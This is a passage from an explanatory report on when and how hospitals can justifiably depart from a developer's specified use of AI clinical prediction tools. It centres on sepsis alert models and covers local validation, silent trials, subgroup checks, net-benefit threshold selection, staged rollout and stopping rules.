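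Many limits on medical use exist for more than one reason. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review a diagnosis protects patients from the model's errors, and it also keeps somebody answerable for the result. If a hospital found that its doctors' corrections made the model's diagnoses worse on average, it would have a good argument against the first reason, but it would still have to say who is answerable to the patient when the model is wrong.

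## When is a departure justified, and how can it be tested first?

A hospital can test whether a model works better with a lower threshold, on a new group of patients or after retraining than it does when used as the developer specified. Such tests cannot settle who should answer to the patient when the model is wrong. People also disagree about whether the developer, the hospital or both together should decide how to act on the results.

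### Leaving it to the developer

A developer can notice failures that no single customer would. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using ESM v2. Suppose a fault in such a model harms one patient in 50,000. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would see one case every five years and would probably blame something else. Together, 731 hospitals of that size would see about 146 cases a year, enough for somebody to find the pattern. But the cases can be pooled only if the hospitals run the same model in the same way and report what happened.

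The developer also answers to regulators for the use it specified, and it often knows about weaknesses that customers have not yet encountered. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) discusses tools that primary-care practices use to rank patients by risk of needing hospital treatment. If a practice uses such a tool for patients or settings it was not designed for, clinicians may overlook complications or direct help to the wrong patients.

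ESM v1 is a difficult case for this position. Hundreds of hospitals used the same coefficients for years before researchers at one of them showed publicly that the model missed most sepsis cases there. Uniform use makes it possible to learn from failures, but only if someone collects and publishes the outcomes. Epic has since weakened the argument by advising each customer to train its own copy of ESM v2.

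### Leaving it to the hospital

The developer's many sites may not include any that resemble the hospital in question. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patients differ between places, measurement methods differ between places, and both change over time. One good result elsewhere therefore can't establish that a model works at this hospital. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation, in which researchers test a model at a site other than the one that built it, with local validation that each hospital repeats. The published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), objects that external validation has become the deciding test before deployment, because researchers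 rarely go on to study whether a deployed model is useful.

The hospital also owes its patients reasonable care regardless of the manual's instructions, and it has evidence that the developer lacks. It knows which of its patients turned out to have sepsis and that one nurse covers the ward at night.

These arguments support measuring a system's performance more strongly than they support changing how it is used. A hospital that finds its model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases has good reason to distrust the model, but it needs separate evidence that a given remedy works. For example, the simple model that Kamran and colleagues built from Michigan's own records ranked patients no better than ESM v1.

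### Deciding together

Whitney and colleagues accept that off-label use of AI in medical imaging, meaning use outside a tool's authorised task or population, can be medically and ethically problematic, but they think a complete ban would sacrifice real benefits. After comparing three models of ethical responsibility, they favour a collective, forward-looking one. Developers, healthcare organisations, clinicians and patients or their representatives would work out beforehand how to make an off-label use safe, rather than argue afterwards about who was to blame.

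This arrangement could address each side's main worry. The hospital contributes its outcomes, the developer contributes its knowledge of the model, and other customers can learn from the result. However, the argument for it is ethical and does not show that patients fare better under such arrangements.

The developer may also have good reasons to stay out. Recommending an unauthorised use may oblige it to seek a new authorisation in the United States, and consenting to a modification can keep it liable in the European Union. A cautious legal department would advise replying that the company supports only the uses in the manual. If every departure needed the developer's agreement, many sensible ones would never happen, and hospitals would make others without telling anyone. A more realistic rule would require the hospital to notify the developer and invite a reply, and would require agreement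 only where the law, the licence or the technology makes it necessary, as is often the case with retraining.

### Hospitals without a data team

All three positions are easier to defend for a large teaching hospital than for a small one. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias.

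The figures improved in the survey's 2024 round, when 71% of hospitals with such models said they had checked most or all of them for accuracy. The share was 76% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system but only 41% among independent ones. The difference by number of beds was smaller, at 65% for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 74% for those with more than 400. Small hospitals can apparently get their models checked if a larger organisation does the work for them. The answers usually came from one person at each hospital, often the chief information officer, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a long silent trial to a brief check in a spreadsheet.

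Deferring to the developer takes the fewest resources for an independent hospital, and is probably the most common policy. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that such hospitals are more likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor's assurances. Some will happen to get a model that works well for them, since ESM v1 tended to do better where sepsis was less common, but they won't know whether theirs does. Giving these hospitals authority over the model would help little if they had no one to exercise it.

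Palmieri and colleagues, who are legal scholars, doubt that thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. They argue that hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch because state licensing agencies have already done much of that work, whereas no such agency exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories to fill that role. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that a coalition with many industry members would entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

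The comparison with licensing works for only some faults. A single test by a central laboratory could have shown every hospital that ESM v1's alerts often came too late. But no laboratory could have chosen a single threshold for ESM v2, because locally trained copies score patients on different scales. Even after a central evaluation, each hospital would need a small local test.

A hospital can arrange some of that test when it buys the product. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, advises hospitals to ask whether the vendor will tune or validate the tool on a sample representative of the place where staff will use it. It also accepts monitoring by vendors or through tools built into the records software. A vendor that checks its own product has a conflict of interest, so the hospital should at least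 see the raw counts of missed cases and false alerts.

The Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certificate in responsible AI use, open to small rural hospitals too. The certificate recognises a hospital's governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff education, according to 24x7 Magazine, but a certified hospital could still be running a poor sepsis model.

Some departures need much less data than others. A small hospital can turn off an alert that nurses find useless, as long as they keep checking patients by hand. It can also adopt a threshold that similar hospitals have tested together, then count its own results. Retraining is a poor choice for a hospital with a few dozen sepsis cases a year, no matter who has the authority to approve it.

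### Conditions for a justified departure

Most professional guidance is about adopting AI and contains little about departing from a developer's instructions. Together with the hospital studies, it supports six conditions for justifying a departure. The table applies them to a hospital that wants to lower its sepsis alert threshold.

| Condition | Would meet it | Would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The specified use fails or leaves a need unmet | The default threshold finds 30% of the hospital's own sepsis cases | A doctor remembers one patient whom the alert missed |
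| A local test | The hospital compares both thresholds on the same recent patients | Another hospital has published a good result |
| A way back | Staff can restore the default within minutes | Nobody recorded the old settings |
| Monitoring | Somebody counts missed cases, false alerts and outcomes every month | The vendor reports the number of alerts once a year |
| A named owner | One clinician can stop the change at any hour | A committee will discuss problems next quarter |
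| Notice to the developer | The hospital reports the change, the software version and the results | The hospital asks the help desk how to open the settings menu |

The first condition stops hospitals from experimenting out of curiosity, but it shouldn't require proof that patients have already come to harm. A need can be unmet even when the product works as described. ESM v2's first-hour rule, for example, leaves some of the sickest patients without a warning.

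Restoring an AI system's earlier configuration may not fully reverse a change. A hospital can restore an old threshold in minutes, and can go back to the model it used before retraining almost as quickly if it kept a copy. But if it stopped manual screening when it made the change, restoring the threshold will not restart that screening. The hospital needs to keep its other safeguards running until it has good evidence that it can do without them.

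The owner should not be the only judge of the change. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a "clinical champion" proposes a new model to a governance group but does not sit on it. Separating these roles would also help with departures, because a doctor who has spent months on a new threshold will find it hard to admit that it isn't working.

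Telling the developer about a departure partly answers the argument for deference. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend two-way communication, so that the vendor hears about local problems and the hospital hears about updates that call for a new check. They also want hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. A report that leaves out the departure could mislead readers into attributing the result to the product as supplied.

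It is less clear what patients should know. The same guidance advises telling them "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent where relevant. Palmieri and colleagues object that these qualifications leave the hard questions unanswered, and that doctors do not normally seek consent for each device they use. A patient can hardly give separate consent to an alert threshold that covers a whole ward. Whitney and colleagues suggest involving patients' representatives, which is more practical here because a representative can ask the committee why it wants the change before it affects anyone.

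The amount of evidence needed to justify a departure should depend on what could go wrong. A change that sends a few more patients for a nurse's check needs less evidence than one that sends patients to a ward with fewer nurses. The College of Radiology similarly accepts that a practitioner may responsibly depart from its guidance because of the patient's condition, limited resources or newer knowledge, and says the practitioner should consider recording the reasons.

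### When there is no time

Testing takes weeks or months, and patients may come to harm in the meantime. Urgency justifies a shorter test if waiting is likely to do more harm than a mistaken departure would. Being busy doesn't justify a shorter test, since most hospitals are always busy.

Stopping an alert is usually easier to justify than extending it. For example, Michigan had little need for a silent trial before it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, because it could turn them back on. A hospital should still check who relies on the alerts and how staff will find at-risk patients without them.

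Before using a score on a new group of patients or for a new decision, a hospital should at least check it against recent records. A hospital that keeps its models' past scores, including those never shown to staff, can do a rough check quickly, as Michigan did with the EDI. It should then repeat the check as more outcomes are recorded.

In an emergency, the hospital can start with a smaller test, launch on several wards at once and tell the developer afterwards. It still needs a named person responsible for the change, a way to reverse it and a record of what happens to patients. It also needs to set an end date, after which it either completes the normal test or restores the specified use. Otherwise, a setting chosen during the emergency may still be in force years later.

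### The retrospective check

Outside an emergency, the hospital first tests the proposed change on past records. Before looking at them, the committee writes down what it wants to change, which patients the change affects and what result would count as success. Otherwise, with enough thresholds, subgroups and definitions of sepsis to choose from, it could make almost any proposal look good. The College of Radiology recommends agreeing on the measures before the evaluation for the same reason.

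An analyst then runs the specified and proposed versions on the same patients. As the studies of ESM v1 showed, scores produced after a doctor had begun treatment should not count as early warnings. If the hospital has retrained the model, the test must use patients from a later period than those used in training.

The number of sepsis cases matters more than the number of patients. If a model finds about 60% of cases, the hospital can estimate how many cases it needs to measure that share within a margin d, at the usual 95% confidence level:

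Cases needed ≈ 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 ÷ d)²

For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives about 370 cases, or more than 12,000 patients if 3% of patients have sepsis. A margin of 10 points needs only 92 cases, or about 3,100 patients. Mass General Brigham's two small critical access hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in a trial of about six months, so at that rate they would need nearly two years to reach 370.

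A good retrospective result is a reason to continue, but it is not enough for bedside use if the predictions will influence care, according to *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of AI for lung problems around surgery. The review recommends a silent trial next, followed where appropriate by live use and a study of its effect on patients. The Coalition for Health AI also places an assessment and a pilot before full deployment.

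### The silent trial

Running the proposed version silently on current patients can reveal practical faults that don't show up in old records. For example, a laboratory result may be timestamped 9 a.m. in the archive but not reach the model until 10. The trial also shows when alerts would arrive. Forty a day may be manageable if they are spread evenly, but not if 25 come during the night shift.

The trial should use the same rules as live use, including any muting of repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff, although it reduced accuracy in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation. Both effects depend on the alert threshold, because a lower threshold produces more early false alarms and therefore more muted hours. The trial should therefore test the threshold and the muting together.

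If the old alert stays live during the trial, the comparison slightly favours it, just as the comparison at four health systems favoured ESM v2. The hospital can reduce this bias by again counting only scores from before the first sign of treatment.

### Checking groups of patients

A change that improves a tool's overall performance can still make it worse for one group. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI warn that a tool built on data from mostly younger, healthy patients may perform worse in older ones. They advise hospitals to check for bias before deployment and again during use. Age is especially important to check in a sepsis model, because ESM v2 produced many more false alarms among older patients at Tufts. A lower alert threshold could give staff on a geriatric ward more false alarms than they can handle, even if it works well everywhere else.

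Even large hospitals have too few cases in some groups to measure a model's performance precisely. Wong and colleagues checked ESM v2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance was closely associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But at Michigan, only 45 of the 1,345 sepsis cases in the main analysis were Hispanic patients and 32 were Asian patients. If the model detected 60% of the 45 Hispanic cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%, so the hospital can't conclude that the model works equally well for Hispanic patients. It can pool data with similar hospitals, or launch the change and keep collecting data, but it should record the result for that group as unknown.

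*From bedside to bench*, a review of clinical prediction research, describes a tension between making a tool work in many places and making it accurate for particular groups. It may be impossible to do both. A local change that improves a tool's average performance by making it perform worse for a small group needs its own justification, and the hospital should consider a different threshold or another screening method for that group.

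### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

Suppose the silent trial covered 10,000 patients, of whom 500 had sepsis.

| | Default threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases found | 150 | 300 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 350 | 200 |
| False alerts | 475 | 1,140 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 21% |

The lower threshold finds twice as many cases but produces 665 more false alerts. To choose, the hospital has to say how many false alerts it would accept for one more case. It can do this by asking staff for the lowest risk at which they would want an alert, which is p. At exactly that risk, the expected benefit of alerting equals the expected cost:

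p × benefit of a true alert = (1 − p) × cost of a false alert

A false alert therefore costs p/(1 − p) as much as a true alert is worth. If staff would want to know about any patient with at least a 10% risk, they accept nine unnecessary checks to find one case, and each false alert counts as one-ninth of a true one. Subtracting the false alerts at that rate gives the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

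Here TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of patients. For the default threshold at p = 10%, the formula gives 150/10,000 − (475/10,000) × 1/9, or about 97 per 10,000 patients. The alert is therefore worth as much as one that finds 97 cases with no false alarms. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p.

| Lowest risk worth an alert (p) | Default threshold, per 10,000 | Lower threshold, per 10,000 |
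|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | 240 |
| 10% | 97 | 173 |
| 20% | 31 | 15 |
| 25% | −8 | −80 |

The lower threshold is clearly better at 10%, and the default is clearly better at 20%. At 25% both figures are negative, so the hospital would do better without either alert.

Lowering the threshold adds 815 alerts, of which 150 (18.4%) are true. The extra alerts are worth having only if staff think an 18.4% chance of sepsis is worth a check. The overall positive predictive value of 21% is the wrong figure for this decision because it includes alerts the hospital would receive anyway.

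This calculation is the best argument for letting hospitals choose their own thresholds. Two hospitals with identical patients and the same software could reasonably choose different values of p, and the developer cannot know how much an unnecessary check burdens a particular ward. The American Medical Association's guide suggests that emergency triage tools should favour sensitivity, even if that means more false alarms, which amounts to choosing a low p. Staff should choose p before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the value that supports the threshold they already prefer.

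A hospital whose staff chose p = 10% has to set its alert threshold by counting true and false alerts at several scores and comparing the net benefit of each. It cannot simply use a score of 10, because ESM v2's raw scores are not calibrated risks.

The formula also treats every true alert as equally useful. Suppose that 40% of the true alerts at both thresholds came after a doctor had started treatment, and the hospital gives those alerts no value. Lowering the threshold then adds 90 useful alerts instead of 150, but still adds 665 false ones. It is now the better choice only if p is below about 12%, instead of 18%. Staff who would want an alert at 15% should therefore keep the default, although the simpler calculation favored lowering it.

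The formula also does not account for alarm fatigue, because it gives the thousandth false alert the same weight as the first. If nurses stop responding to alerts, the lower threshold could help fewer patients in practice.

In a small hospital with 1,000 patients and 50 sepsis cases, the lower threshold would add about 82 alerts, 15 of them true. With so few alerts, the underlying share that are true could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 30%, which covers most of the values of p that staff might choose. The hospital would need pooled data or a longer trial before it could use net benefit to decide whether to lower the threshold.

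### Launching the change in stages

If the proposed version does well, the hospital turns it on for a few staff or one ward. The College of Radiology allows this kind of limited launch as part of local testing. Staff need to know what has changed, especially if they work on wards with different thresholds, and they need to keep using their existing safeguards.

A hospital can also use a staged launch to test whether patients benefit. It can draw lots for the order in which wards get the change, then compare wards that have the new version with wards that don't yet. It can also divide individual patients into groups, as MetroHealth did. Starting with the keenest ward is easier to organise, but its patients might have improved anyway because its staff were paying attention.

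### Monitoring and stopping

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. A sepsis alert is in the first group, and useful measures for it include missed cases, false alerts, the time from alert to treatment, and deaths or transfers to intensive care. The College of Radiology also suggests tracking how often staff engage with a tool's output or override it. Many overrides could mean the staff need training or the model is wrong, so somebody has to read a sample of the cases to find out which.

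Because staff are now acting on the alerts, the hospital should measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. It also needs to repeat the test when the developer releases a new version. A threshold chosen for the old version may work quite differently on the new one, and the developer may not know that the hospital changed the threshold.

Before launch, the committee writes down which results would make it stop. In the example above, the hospital expected about 18% of the extra alerts to be true, and its staff had chosen a p of 10%. It could review the first 200 extra alerts and restore the default if fewer than 20 are true. If the 18% estimate is right, about 37 of the 200 should be true, and the chance of stopping by mistake is well under 1%. If only 5% are true, the hospital will almost certainly stop. The owner should also be able to stop sooner, for instance if nurses can't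 keep up or a patient dies after staff ignored a correct alert.

A change that reduces the number of alerts needs a different rule. When a hospital raises its alert threshold, staff will notice the drop in alerts at once, but they won't see which patients the system now misses. The hospital has to review the records of every patient who developed sepsis, including those who never triggered an alert, and count how many the old threshold would have flagged but the new one did not.
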